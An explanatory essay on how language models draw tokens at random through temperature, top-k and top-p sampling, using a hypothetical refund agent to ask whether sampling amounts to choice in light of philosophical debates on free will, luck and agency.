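# Whether random sampling in language models amounts to choice, and what randomness contributes to agency

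## How a language model's words are drawn, and what would count as choosing them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A separate procedure then determines which one comes next, usually by drawing at random, so that a continuation with a probability of 30 per cent is drawn about 30 times in a hundred. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, and AI agents, which are programs that let a language model operate tools such as databases, e-mail and payment systems, work the same way. Sending the same request twice can therefore produce different answers or actions.

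When a person answers the same request differently on two days, we usually suppose that they thought again, but a language model's answers can differ just because a random step helps select its words. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether chance helps to make an action free or merely makes it a matter of luck. They argued mostly about human beings, in whom nobody could point to the chance event. In a language model, the random step is a few lines of code that an engineer can read, adjust or switch off. We can ask whether this random draw is itself a choice, and whether a language model can choose at all, with or without it. Even if the draw is not a choice, the model might be able to choose in some other way.

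### One generation step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, describes a single step from the incoming text to the next token.

What comes in is the context: the instructions of the business that deploys the model (the operator), the conversation so far, any documents or tool results, and whatever the model has already produced of its present reply. The network converts all this into a vector, a list of numbers $h$ attached to the last position in the text. A mechanism called attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so $h$ reflects the whole context and not only the last word. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has a vector $w_i$ of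 its own, which the network learned in training, and its score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a constant, also learned. The score is high when the two vectors line up. Once training is over, $w_i$ and $b_i$ stay put and only $h$ varies with the context. If something in a customer's message is to bear on the next token, it has to do so through $h$.

Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

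$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them sum to one. $T$ is the temperature, and at $T = 1$ the formula uses the scores as they are. A lower temperature puts more of the total probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

So far nothing random has happened. The network has produced a list of probabilities, and under controlled conditions it will produce the same list from the same context every time. Turning the list into an actual token is the job of decoding. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, takes the likeliest token at every step:

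$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \, p_i$$

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that calling language models inherently stochastic is imprecise, since the same network can run with either a random or a deterministic decoder.

To sample a token, the program divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, with each segment as long as its token's probability. It then generates a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and draws the token whose segment contains $u$. The number only looks random, because a deterministic program computes it from a seed.

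Two common settings shorten the list of candidates beforehand. Both keep a set $S$ of the likeliest tokens, drop the rest and rescale:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad q_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With top-k, $S$ holds the $k$ likeliest tokens. With top-p, the program ranks the tokens from likeliest to least likely, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and $S$ holds the first $m$ of them, where

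$$m = \min\{\, n : p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(n)} \ge p \,\}$$

so $S$ is small when the model's probabilities are concentrated and large when they are spread out.

Developers introduced random sampling to improve the text, not to give the model freedom. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, while unrestricted sampling occasionally picks one of the thousands of very unlikely tokens. Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p in 2020 to avoid both faults.

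After each draw, the program appends the new token to the context and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens involves 200 draws, each made from probabilities that depend on the earlier results. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens.

### The refund example

Suppose that a shop uses an AI agent to deal with complaints. A customer reports that a parcel arrived damaged, and the agent's next step may be to pay a refund, escalate the case to a human colleague, ask for more information, or refuse. Treat each step as a single token, and let the network give them scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. (In practice a command such as "escalate" may take several tokens, and two runs part ways at the first piece that differs.) Here are the probabilities under four settings, rounded, with the step that a draw of 0.60 produces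 in each case:

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| escalate | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| ask | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0 |
| refuse | −1.0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Result of a draw of 0.60** | | refund | escalate | escalate | refund |

At temperature 1, "refund" covers the interval from 0 to 0.53 and "escalate" covers 0.53 to 0.85. A draw of 0.60 selects "escalate", and the case goes to a human. At temperature 0.5, the interval for "refund" extends to 0.70, so the same draw selects "refund" and the customer gets a refund. Top-p sampling at 0.8 has the same effect, even at temperature 1. It keeps the most probable words until their total reaches at least 0.8. Here those are "refund" and "escalate", which total 0.85, and the program drops the others. Rescaling the two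 probabilities to sum to 1 raises "refund" to 0.62, so a draw of 0.60 selects it.

The customer's message, the network's scores and the random number are the same in every column. Only a setting outside the network differs, and it determines whether the customer gets the money now.

The order of the tokens along the line also affects what this customer gets, although it has nothing to do with the parcel and nobody would think of it as a consideration. If the four steps were stacked in reverse order, with "refuse" first, a draw of 0.60 at temperature 1 would yield "refund" instead of "escalate". Over many customers the order makes no difference, since about 53 in a hundred get an immediate refund either way.

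Some draws matter much more than others. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in wording, where two replies differ but do the same job, from variation in action. Most draws in a long reply affect only the wording, if anything. But an agent's program reads certain tokens as commands, and if one of those tokens differs, the agent calls a different tool and continues from a different result.

### Who controls the settings in 2026

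For years developers could set the temperature. Google, for instance, let users of its Gemini models choose any value from 0 to 2, with 1 as the default. Developers can no longer set it for most of the leading models of late 2026.

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current model, the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k because some values make the request fail. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can also reject them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", so that the model answers without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers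 cannot use temperature or top-p with those two models.

Google deprecated all three settings on July 21, 2026, about twelve weeks before it released Gemini 4 Argon (Google, 2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released that day, ignore any values a developer sends for them (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). A developer's account, *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, adds that Google plans to reject requests that set these values in future generations, and that Google suggests giving the model written instructions to get more predictable output.

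A model can still sample at random when users can't change its sampling settings. In thinking mode, Xiaomi's MiMo models override the user's settings and sample at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, according to the company's *Model Hyperparameters*. At those values, the refund agent could never refuse this customer, because the probabilities of the first three options already add up to 0.97. A draw of 0.60 would still escalate the case. Moonshot AI also locks both settings on one of its hosted Kimi models but leaves them adjustable on others. People who run a model on their own hardware keep full control. Hydari and Iqbal, for example, run GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, at temperature 0.8 and top-k 50.

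So the refund example needs a small correction. For most leading models, the company that built the model sets the temperature, and the shop may not know the setting. Either way, people decide in advance, for all customers at once, how much the random number will matter.

### Choosing, picking and tossing a coin

In everyday speech, "choose" covers nearly any case of taking one thing rather than another. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser proposed a narrower use in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). By their definition, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose among alternatives when what we take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". We pick when we are indifferent and take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's standard case is a row of identical soup cans in a supermarket. A shopper may have good reasons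 to want soup, and even this brand, but has no reason to take the third can instead of the fourth. Sunstein thinks that life is full of picking and that picking has the advantage of being easier than choosing.

In *The Concept of Picking*, the political theorist Peter Stone distinguishes picking from tossing a coin, though the two look alike. Someone picking a can simply takes one. Two flatmates who toss a coin over the washing-up let the coin decide and agree to abide by the result. They may have had an excellent reason to toss it, such as fairness, and in that sense they chose to toss it, but neither of them chose the result.

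The draw in the refund example resembles the coin more than the soup cans. Picking requires that no reason favours one option over another, but the network scores "refund" well above "refuse". If we generously treat the scores as something like preferences, the example is not a case of indifference. Yet those preferences don't determine the result either, because a draw of 0.60 selects the second-best option when the best was available. The draw is therefore a weighted lottery. The scores and the temperature explain why "refund" had a 53 percent chance, but nothing beyond the number 0.60 explains why this customer's case went to a human instead. If two options had exactly equal scores, sampling would come closer to picking, though a separate device would still break the tie.

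Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Opting* that ordinary decision theory holds mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Whether to refund a customer is a medium-sized decision, the kind people make for reasons. Oddly, the sampler settles it by the same procedure it uses to settle whether a sentence begins with "The" or "A".

Authorship and reasons-responsiveness also bear on whether an action belongs to whoever performs it. An agent is the author of an action when it is the agent's own, so that the agent can answer for it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) illustrates this by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives somebody, and is open to blame, with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, and normally is not, although the person's body moved in both cases. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise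 reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) made it central to the debate on responsibility. A commuter who takes an umbrella only when rain is forecast shows this capacity, while one who cannot leave the house without an umbrella, whatever the forecast, does not show it on that point.

An action can apparently be fully one's own even if its last step is arbitrary. A shopper who had no reason to pick the third can on the shelf rather than the fourth still took it, and if she didn't pay, her lack of a reason would not excuse her. This is the best starting point for arguing that random sampling can be part of a choice, but it is hard to say what in a language model would correspond to the shopper.

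Reasons-responsiveness is easier to locate, at least in outline. If the complaint said instead that the parcel arrived intact and the customer only disliked the colour, we would expect the four scores to change. The random number would not change in response, because the program that generates it takes no input from the message. Any sensitivity the system has to the facts of the case is therefore in the scores, and the draw can only pass it on or, as with 0.60, partly override it. Whether a change in scores amounts to recognising a reason is a much harder question.

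### Why varied answers look like choice

A chatbot that answers the same question in two ways gives the impression of deciding, while a vending machine that drops the same can at every press of a button does not. Many people take the ability to have done otherwise as a mark of a free decision, and the chatbot did do otherwise when given the same words. Keshet argues that this variation amounts to neither choice nor authorship, while granting that it "might superficially resemble choice among alternatives."

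Generating text one token at a time makes a random draw look more like a decision. If the draw lands on "escalate", that token joins the context, and the network computes every later token from a text in which the case has already gone to a human. The message to the customer will then most likely explain why a colleague should look at the case. If the draw had landed on "refund", the message would most likely have explained the refund. Read by itself, either run looks like a decision followed by the reasons for it.

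Many current models write out reasoning before they act. The program draws that reasoning token by token too, so two runs may reason differently and arrive at different actions. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the network as exploring several paths internally and selecting among them. In a standard model, each pass through the network applies the same operations in the same order, without branching. Some applications do generate several candidate answers and then compare them. But developers added that comparison stage on top of the sampler, and the random draw itself does not compare alternatives.

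Greedy decoding separates the two questions. Without the random draw, the refund agent pays this customer on every run. If the draw was what made its action a choice, the agent no longer chooses, even though the scores are the same and it takes the highest-scoring step. That is hard to believe, and anyone who rejects it must look for the model's capacity to choose, if it has one, somewhere other than in the draw. Someone who thinks the greedy agent doesn't choose either has a different objection, about the network or how it came by its scores, and restoring the draw would hardly answer it.

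### What might be doing the choosing

"The model chose to escalate" can refer to at least three different things.

"The model" may mean the network alone, the trained weights that turn a context into scores. At temperature 1, those scores give "refund" a probability of 0.53 and "escalate" 0.32, but the network does not select a token. If choosing means settling on one option, the network alone at most ranks the options. A separate sampling step draws a token, which the network then receives as part of its next context.

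It may also mean the network together with its sampler. This combination does select an output, and the random number is now part of its internal workings. But so are the temperature and top-p settings, which someone at a company fixed and which were enough to reverse the outcome in the refund example. Anyone who claims that this combination chooses has to explain why these settings belong to the chooser any more than the coin belongs to the flatmates.

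The widest candidate is the whole agent, which includes the network, the sampler, the operator's instructions, the memory, the tools and the loop that feeds results back in. Hydari and Iqbal describe such a system by its state, which comprises the user's goal, the conversation, stored or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The system produces text, the program treats the text as an action, the action returns an observation, and the state changes. A single draw in this system need not be final. An agent that draws "refund" may look up the order, find that the shop has already repaid the customer, and stop. If it would have reached the right outcome from almost any first draw, the draw had little effect beyond changing the steps it took to get there. If the payment goes out at once and can't be recalled, a draw with probability 0.60 decided the outcome,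 however elaborate the rest of the system is.

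## Philosophical arguments on whether chance helps or harms control

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) reported that people sometimes described a "digital computer with a random element" as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". Such a machine's instructions include throwing a die, or some electronic equivalent, and storing the result. Turing did not argue the point, but he noted that nobody can normally tell from watching a machine whether it has a random element, because using the digits of π instead produces similar behaviour. So if dice made a machine free and the digits of π did not, its users could not normally tell whether it was free.

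### The dilemma

People appeal to randomness because determinism seems to threaten freedom. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Suppose it is true, and a human clerk refuses a customer a refund. The refusal follows from the laws and the state of the world before the clerk was born. The clerk had no say over either, or over what follows from them, so it seems the clerk had no say over the refusal. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known modern version of this reasoning, called the Consequence Argument, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

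Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will. Those who also believe that people have free will are called libertarians, a term unrelated to the political one. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true. Most of them think acting freely means acting on one's own wants and reasons without compulsion, and some, such as Christian List, argue that people would be able to do otherwise even in a deterministic world.

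An incompatibilist can readily deny that the greedy version of the refund agent chooses freely, because it would pay this customer on every repetition. Adding chance would allow a different outcome, but it would also create a problem for the agent's control. Robert Kane describes this problem in *Free Will* as sharply as any of his opponents, although he had by then been working on a defence of libertarianism for 45 years. In his example, Jane deliberates about whether to spend her holiday in Hawaii or Colorado, and comes to prefer Hawaii. If her choice is undetermined, exactly the same deliberation might have ended in her choosing Colorado. Kane grants that she might well wonder then what had gone wrong, and perhaps see a neurologist.

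A determined act seems not to be up to the agent, and an undetermined one seems to be a matter of luck. Anyone who accepts both claims must either deny that we have free will, whether or not the world turns out to be deterministic, or agree with van Inwagen that we have it but that how we do is a mystery.

### The luck objection from Hume to Mele

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that liberty, when opposed to necessity rather than constraint, "is the same thing with chance". He thought that this would ruin responsibility, because actions are brief and can bring a person honour or infamy only if they come from something lasting in that person's character. Hume concluded that if we deny necessity, a man is as innocent after the most horrid crime as he was at birth.

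R. E. Hobart (the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller) made the same point more forcefully in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934). He argued that an uncaused act of will is no more a man's own than one that a "freakish demon" has put into his mind. He compared it to a man's legs suddenly carrying him somewhere he did not want to go. Hobart left open whether people contain small undetermined swervings of this kind, but he held that any such swervings would reduce freedom in proportion to their size. Van Inwagen later called this family of objections the Mind argument because so many of them had appeared in the journal *Mind*, as Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) explains.

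Hobart defined character as the sum of a man's tendencies to action, considered in their relative strength. The refund agent's probabilities are a list of such tendencies and their strengths. If anything in the system corresponds to character, it is the network that produces this list, and the random number is not part of the list. When a draw of 0.60 escalates the case, a weaker tendency prevails over a stronger one. On Hobart's account, sampling therefore reduces the agent's control, while greedy decoding would not.

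Modern libertarians argue that an undetermined act can still have causes, because a cause can make an event more probable without making it certain. Hume and Hobart both supposed that such an act would have no cause. The damaged parcel made a refund likely, and if the agent pays, the damage is part of the reason, even though the random draw might have gone the other way.

Alfred Mele's version of the objection, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), allows for causes of this kind. If a man decides to steal, and his decision was undetermined until he made it, then there is a possible world exactly like ours up to that moment in which he decides not to. Nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference between the two worlds, so the difference seems to be just luck. Kearns and Mele quote John Martin Fischer, who locates the problem in differences between worlds "that are not accompanied by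 differences in antecedent conditions". The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found Mele's case against three leading libertarians, Kane, Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke, powerful and convincing. Mele presents luck as a problem that libertarians ought to solve, and does not conclude that it defeats libertarianism.

One proposed solution is that the man's reasons do explain the difference. His desire for money made stealing more likely and explains the theft if he steals, while his desire to act rightly would have explained his holding back. Christopher Franklin has developed replies of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. These desires explain each decision by itself, but it is less clear that they explain why the man stole rather than holding back, since he had both desires in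 both worlds.

Mele suggests a different solution, based on how the probabilities came about. A person's past actions help form the habits and desires that make some decisions more likely than others, so she may be partly responsible for those probabilities. The same question then arises about her childhood decisions, but less is at stake in them. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves a little credit, even if he might have snatched it.

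In reinforcement learning, a language model's earlier outputs, many of them drawn at random, also help shape its present probabilities. Developers score the outputs and adjust the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. But the developers decide what to reward. Mele's solution also works only if the boy deserves some credit to begin with, and whether a model deserves any is the question in dispute.

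### Replaying the same moment

Van Inwagen turned the comparison between worlds into a thought experiment in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Its steps are these:

1. Alice must either lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose that she did so freely and that, as libertarians require, nothing determined it.
2. God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in shortly before, and lets it run forward again. This time Alice may lie.
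3. God repeats this many times, and the proportion of lies settles down. In the passage that Peped quotes, Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after about a thousand replays.
4. As we watch, we become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.
5. The original occasion was no different from any of the replays. So what she did then was a matter of chance too, and it is hard to see how it was up to her.

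We can run this experiment on software by returning the refund agent to the same state 1,000 times, with the same message and a temperature of 1, and generating a new random number each time. (If we also reset the random number generator, every run will give the same result.) We should expect about 532 refunds, 323 escalations, 119 requests for more information and 26 refusals, though the number of refunds will typically differ from 532 by about 16. Suppose run 726 ends in a refund and run 727 in an escalation to a human colleague. The network did the same arithmetic and gave "refund" the highest score in both runs, so nothing about the agent explains why they ended differently.

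Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very long series of replays: the share of one choice might settle somewhere between 0 and 1, the agent might choose the same thing every time, or the share might keep changing. Arguably, neither of the other results looks better for the agent than a stable share between 0 and 1. Someone who does the same thing in every replay looks determined, and someone whose share never settles hardly looks more in command of herself.

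So the ratio of 532 to 323 does not by itself show that the refund agent lacks control. Our knowledge of how the ratio comes about is much stronger evidence. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, the philosopher Seth Shabo imagines the closest parallel to a sampler, a machine called the Randomizer that uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one with equal probability. Clara can start it by turning a key, which commits her to a large bet on red. It may be up to her whether either lamp lights. Once she has turned the key, it is not up to anyone which one does. Shabo thinks nobody will dispute this.

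He then supposes that scientists have hidden a smaller device in Clara's head, which works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain just before she decides whether to turn the key, and leaves her equally likely to form either intention. When it fails, she decides through her own undetermined deliberation, and by coincidence the odds are again even. The four combinations of device on or off and key turned or not are therefore equally likely. The scene is then replayed 1,632 times. Shabo argues that with the device on, Clara's decision is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp, and that we can't find anything that makes it more up to her with the device off. She does act for her own reasons when the device is off, but she had reasons on both sides, and acting on one set does not show that it was up to her which set prevailed.

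Libertarians will resist Shabo's step from the device to the undisturbed Clara. He doesn't claim to have proved them wrong beyond doubt, but he thinks they owe an account of the difference. Both sides accept his starting point, that nobody controls the output of a known randomising device once it is running. Undetermined human decisions may or may not be like that, but the random step in a language model certainly is, because engineers built it to be. To defend Clara's control over her decision, a libertarian has to show that chance works differently in her than in the lamp, and this wouldn't show that anyone controls the lamp's output.

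### Kane's divided will

Kane agrees that chance and open alternatives are not enough for free will. He imagines standing at a coffee machine, meaning to press the button for coffee without cream, but pressing the one for coffee with cream because of a random misfire in his brain. His action was undetermined, and he could have done otherwise, but he did not press that button freely. Kane argues that free will requires a person to be able to act in more than one way willingly, on purpose and for reasons.

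About 26 times in 1,000, the refund agent refuses a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. These refusals look very much like pressing the wrong coffee button. Its escalations are more promising, because there are good reasons to let a colleague look at the case.

Kane requires chance in only some free acts. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other than break with Rome, he may have been right and still have been responsible, provided that his own earlier choices had made him that sort of man. At least some of those choices must have been undetermined. Kane calls them self-forming actions and thinks that they occur when we are torn between motives. In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane supposes that two networks of neurons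 are active in her brain, one for each set of motives, and that each produces noise that hinders the other. She is in effect making two efforts at once, and she chooses when one of them reaches a threshold. Whether she stops or walks on, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, despite the chance of failure.

Kane concedes that indeterminism reduces people's control over what they are trying to do, but he denies that it reduces their responsibility when they succeed. He describes a husband who, in a rage, brings his arm down on his wife's glass table. Random noise in his nerves makes it uncertain whether the table will break, but if it does, he can hardly say that chance broke it. Similarly, if three assassins have a 50, an 80 and a 100 percent chance of hitting a prime minister, and all three hit, they are equally guilty.

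The examples are persuasive about the husband and the assassins, but it is doubtful that they carry over to the businesswoman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that trying to make two incompatible choices at once does not seem rational. Kane answers that it can be, if both sets of motives matter to her and she wants to give each a fighting chance. A deeper objection is that the husband is responsible for breaking the table because he swung his arm freely. Kane therefore needs the woman's efforts to be free already, and has to explain how they came to be free. He appeals to the character she formed through earlier free choices, but she had no such character when she made her earliest choices. *The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*, Palmer's 2025 review of Kane's 2024 book, still gives control over undetermined actions as one of two central concerns about libertarian views.

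Even if Kane is right about the businesswoman, his account does not extend to the sampler, because of when the chance occurs. Kane complains that his critics picture her making an effort until, at the last instant, chance "takes over" and decides the issue. He argues that there is no such instant, because the indeterminacy is a property of the effort, which lasts until she has chosen. The critics' picture does fit sampling in a language model, where the random draw comes only after the network has finished computing its scores.

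Softmax has a rough counterpart to one part of Kane's account, in which the pull of each option is an obstacle to choosing the other. If we raise the score of "escalate" from 1.5 to 2.0, level with "refund", the probability of a refund falls from 0.53 to 0.44, although its own score hasn't changed. But the scores compete before the draw, and the random number comes from the same generator, with the same spread, whether the case is hard or completely one-sided.

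### Torn decisions and the disappearing agent

Mark Balaguer's account does not require the double effort. His *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010) concentrates on torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for several options, cannot tell which reasons are best, and decides without settling that question. (Information Philosopher's *Free Will* credits Kane with the idea.) For example, someone might waver for a week between two job offers and, with an hour left, simply accept one. Balaguer argues that if nothing beforehand determined which job she took, the decision was hers in the fullest sense, because she made it consciously, on purpose and for reasons she had, and nothing outside her conscious thinking pushed her towards one job. In his view, the decision would have been less her own if a hidden process in her brain had tipped the balance. He thinks neuroscientists have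 not established whether torn decisions are in fact undetermined in this way.

The original refund agent's scores favour a refund, so it is not torn. With the two scores level at 2.0, it is about as close to being torn as a list of scores allows. Even then, the chance is in the wrong place for Balaguer's account, in which the undetermined event is the conscious decision itself and nothing else tips the balance. In the level case, the sampler's random number tips it. A number below 0.44 produces a refund, and one from there to 0.88 produces an escalation. The agent is like someone who can't decide between two jobs and flips a coin, except that the agent did not decide to use the sampler.

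Derk Pereboom doubts that Balaguer's account gives even a person enough of a role in making her decisions. Balaguer offers an event-causal theory, in which events such as a person's having certain reasons cause her decision. Most philosophers class Kane's theory as event-causal too, though Kane now rejects the label. If a woman's moral motives favour a decision exactly as strongly as her self-interest opposes it, the events leading up to the decision give it a probability of about one half, so they do not settle whether she will make it. In an event-causal theory only events can cause anything, so nothing else about her could settle it either. Pereboom calls this the problem of the disappearing agent, because the woman has no role in settling which decision she makes.

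Balaguer replies, roughly, that a person settles a torn decision by consciously making it, and that she need not do anything further. Laura Ekstrom, another event-causal libertarian, revised her account in response to objections from Pereboom and Clarke. Whichever side is right about people, Balaguer's reply does not work for the refund agent. If the agent is the network alone, it has finished computing before anything is settled. If we count the sampler as part of the agent, something in the agent does settle the result. But that thing is a number unrelated to the customer, and counting it as part of the agent gives the agent no more control over it.

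### Agents as causes

O'Connor, like other defenders of agent causation, holds that when someone decides freely, the person herself causes the new intention. On his view, a person is a lasting thing, not an event, and no earlier events determine what she will cause. Clarke once defended a version in which her reasons also help cause the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this version with Leo, who is deliberating whether to lie. His reasons give both decisions some probability, but neither will happen unless Leo causes it.

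Mele and van Inwagen object that luck remains a problem. In exactly the same circumstances Leo might have caused a decision to lie, and nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference. A defender can reply that the difference isn't luck, since it consists in Leo's using his free will in one way instead of the other. It is hard to say whether that explains anything. Hobart would have thought it doesn't. He tells the story of a German pastor who explained a steam locomotive to his villagers, part by part. They nodded eagerly, then said there must be a horse inside. Hobart thought it was the same mistake to suppose that a person has an inner self that decides independently of their preferences. Pereboom, who takes a position between the two sides, thinks that only agent causation would give us free will, but that the evidence is against its existence.

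An agent-causal theory requires less of chance than event-causal theories do. It requires only that earlier events leave the outcome open, so that the agent can settle it. In a sampled language model, the probabilities also leave the outcome open, but a random number settles it, so nothing remains for an agent to cause. One could answer that every lasting thing has causal powers of its own, as some agent-causal theorists believe, and that a computer is a lasting thing. But then an electron may also be an undetermined source of what it does, as the Stanford entry points out. A free agent might differ from an electron in that it acts for a purpose. If so, whether a language model is a free agent would depend on whether it has purposes, and the sampler has no bearing on that.

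### Chance first, judgement afterwards

Two-stage models place the chance earlier, before the agent weighs anything up. William James is often credited with the first, in *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884). He asked his audience to suppose that it was still a matter of chance whether he would walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street, meaning only that both were really possible and that he had yet to choose. Daniel Dennett, himself a compatibilist, developed a more mechanical version in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978). In his model, a partly random process brings considerations to mind, and the agent discards those that seem irrelevant, reasons about the rest and decides accordingly. Chance may affect whether someone with a job offer thinks of the long commute, but if she does, she gives it the weight she thinks it deserves.

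This avoids most of the luck objection. In Mele's version, chance affects only which of certain beliefs come to mind. We would not control whether those beliefs came to mind even if determinism were true, so we lose hardly any control. It is less clear that we gain any freedom. The woman had no say over whether the commute occurred to her. If her decision followed inevitably from the thoughts she did have, an incompatibilist should add that she had no say over that connection either, and the Consequence Argument's reasoning then applies to her as it did to the clerk. Two-stage models therefore give chance a sensible role, but they are a poor answer to the incompatibilist's worry about determinism.

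If a model samples at random after it has evaluated the options, the stages are in the wrong order. A person who worked this way would think hard about a job offer, conclude that she should probably take it, and then roll a weighted die to decide whether to accept.

Over a longer stretch of text, chance can come before evaluation. If the refund agent writes out some reasoning before it acts, an early draw may determine whether the reasoning mentions that the customer enclosed a photograph of the damage. If it does, the network computes its four scores from text that includes this detail. If the score for "refund" then rises from 2.0 to 6.0, its probability at temperature 1 becomes 0.98, and the final draw leaves very little to chance. Chance has affected which considerations came up, and the network's evaluation has determined nearly everything else. This is close to what Dennett described,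 if the written reasoning actually drives the action.

Applications that generate several candidates and then select one fit the model better still, because they keep the two stages apart. How much the chance contributes depends on the task. Let the refund agent draw five candidate steps at temperature 1, and let the program keep whichever has the highest score. The probability that at least one of the five is "refund" is

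$$1 - (1 - 0.532)^5 \approx 0.98$$

so the customer is now almost certain to get the money at once. With ten candidates the figure is above 0.999. The more candidates the program draws, the more closely it imitates greedy decoding. When there are only four fixed options, and the selector uses the same scores that produced the candidates, the random stage adds nothing except a small risk of missing the best one.

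Chance adds more when the options are open-ended. Asked for five different ways to settle the complaint, the model might suggest sending a replacement or letting the customer keep the damaged item at half price. Greedy decoding might never have produced the second idea. A selector can then compare the proposals by their cost to the shop and their fairness to the customer, so chance supplies an option without determining whether it is chosen. That holds only if the selector does not sample its own verdict. If the selector is another language model running at temperature 1, the final choice is again a random draw.

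The selector also has to belong to the agent in some sense. Some programs take the most common answer among the candidates, which makes the result steadier but doesn't involve comparing reasons. Others use a separate scoring model that developers trained to their own standards. In the arrangement most like Dennett's, the same network proposes the candidates and later judges them. Even there, the part we might call choosing is the judging. The network's selection would be no more or less a choice if the candidates came from Turing's digits of π, or from a list that an employee of the shop had typed in that morning.

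## Philosophical arguments on whether a language model can choose

If choosing means judging options on the basis of reasons, a language model can choose only if its network can judge. Some writers think no language model can do this, however the program selects tokens. Others think some models already do, and that random sampling plays no part in it.

### Keshet's case against the model

Keshet, an engineering researcher at the Technion in Haifa, argues in five steps:

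1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet calls this second ability self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
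5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything they produce.

A shop assistant who promises a refund by Friday has committed herself in this sense. She knows she will have broken her word if the money doesn't arrive, and she can then admit it or make excuses.

In philosophy, intentionality means aboutness, and has little to do with intending. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken. Its reading is about the temperature only because people built it and read it that way. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic, because the thought means something to the person who has it, and calls the reading's aboutness derived.

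Keshet gives several reasons for step 4. John Searle argued in 1980 that following rules for shuffling symbols does not amount to understanding them, and Keshet thinks that language models do exactly this, using rules learned from statistics. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire meaning, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Keshet adds that a model has no single point of view from which it could endorse or disown an output. Finally, Keshet says of the program's sampling that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

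Only this last ground involves the random draw. If the shop switched its refund agent to greedy decoding, the points about symbols, grounding and ownership would still apply. Keshet lists greedy decoding among the "sampling strategies", although it involves no random draw. So despite its title, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* makes a case against the model that hardly depends on sampling. Keshet's point about sampling is only that variation cannot supply the missing authorship, and even a libertarian like Kane would agree with that. Step 3 includes the statement that free will does not depend on indeterminism as such.

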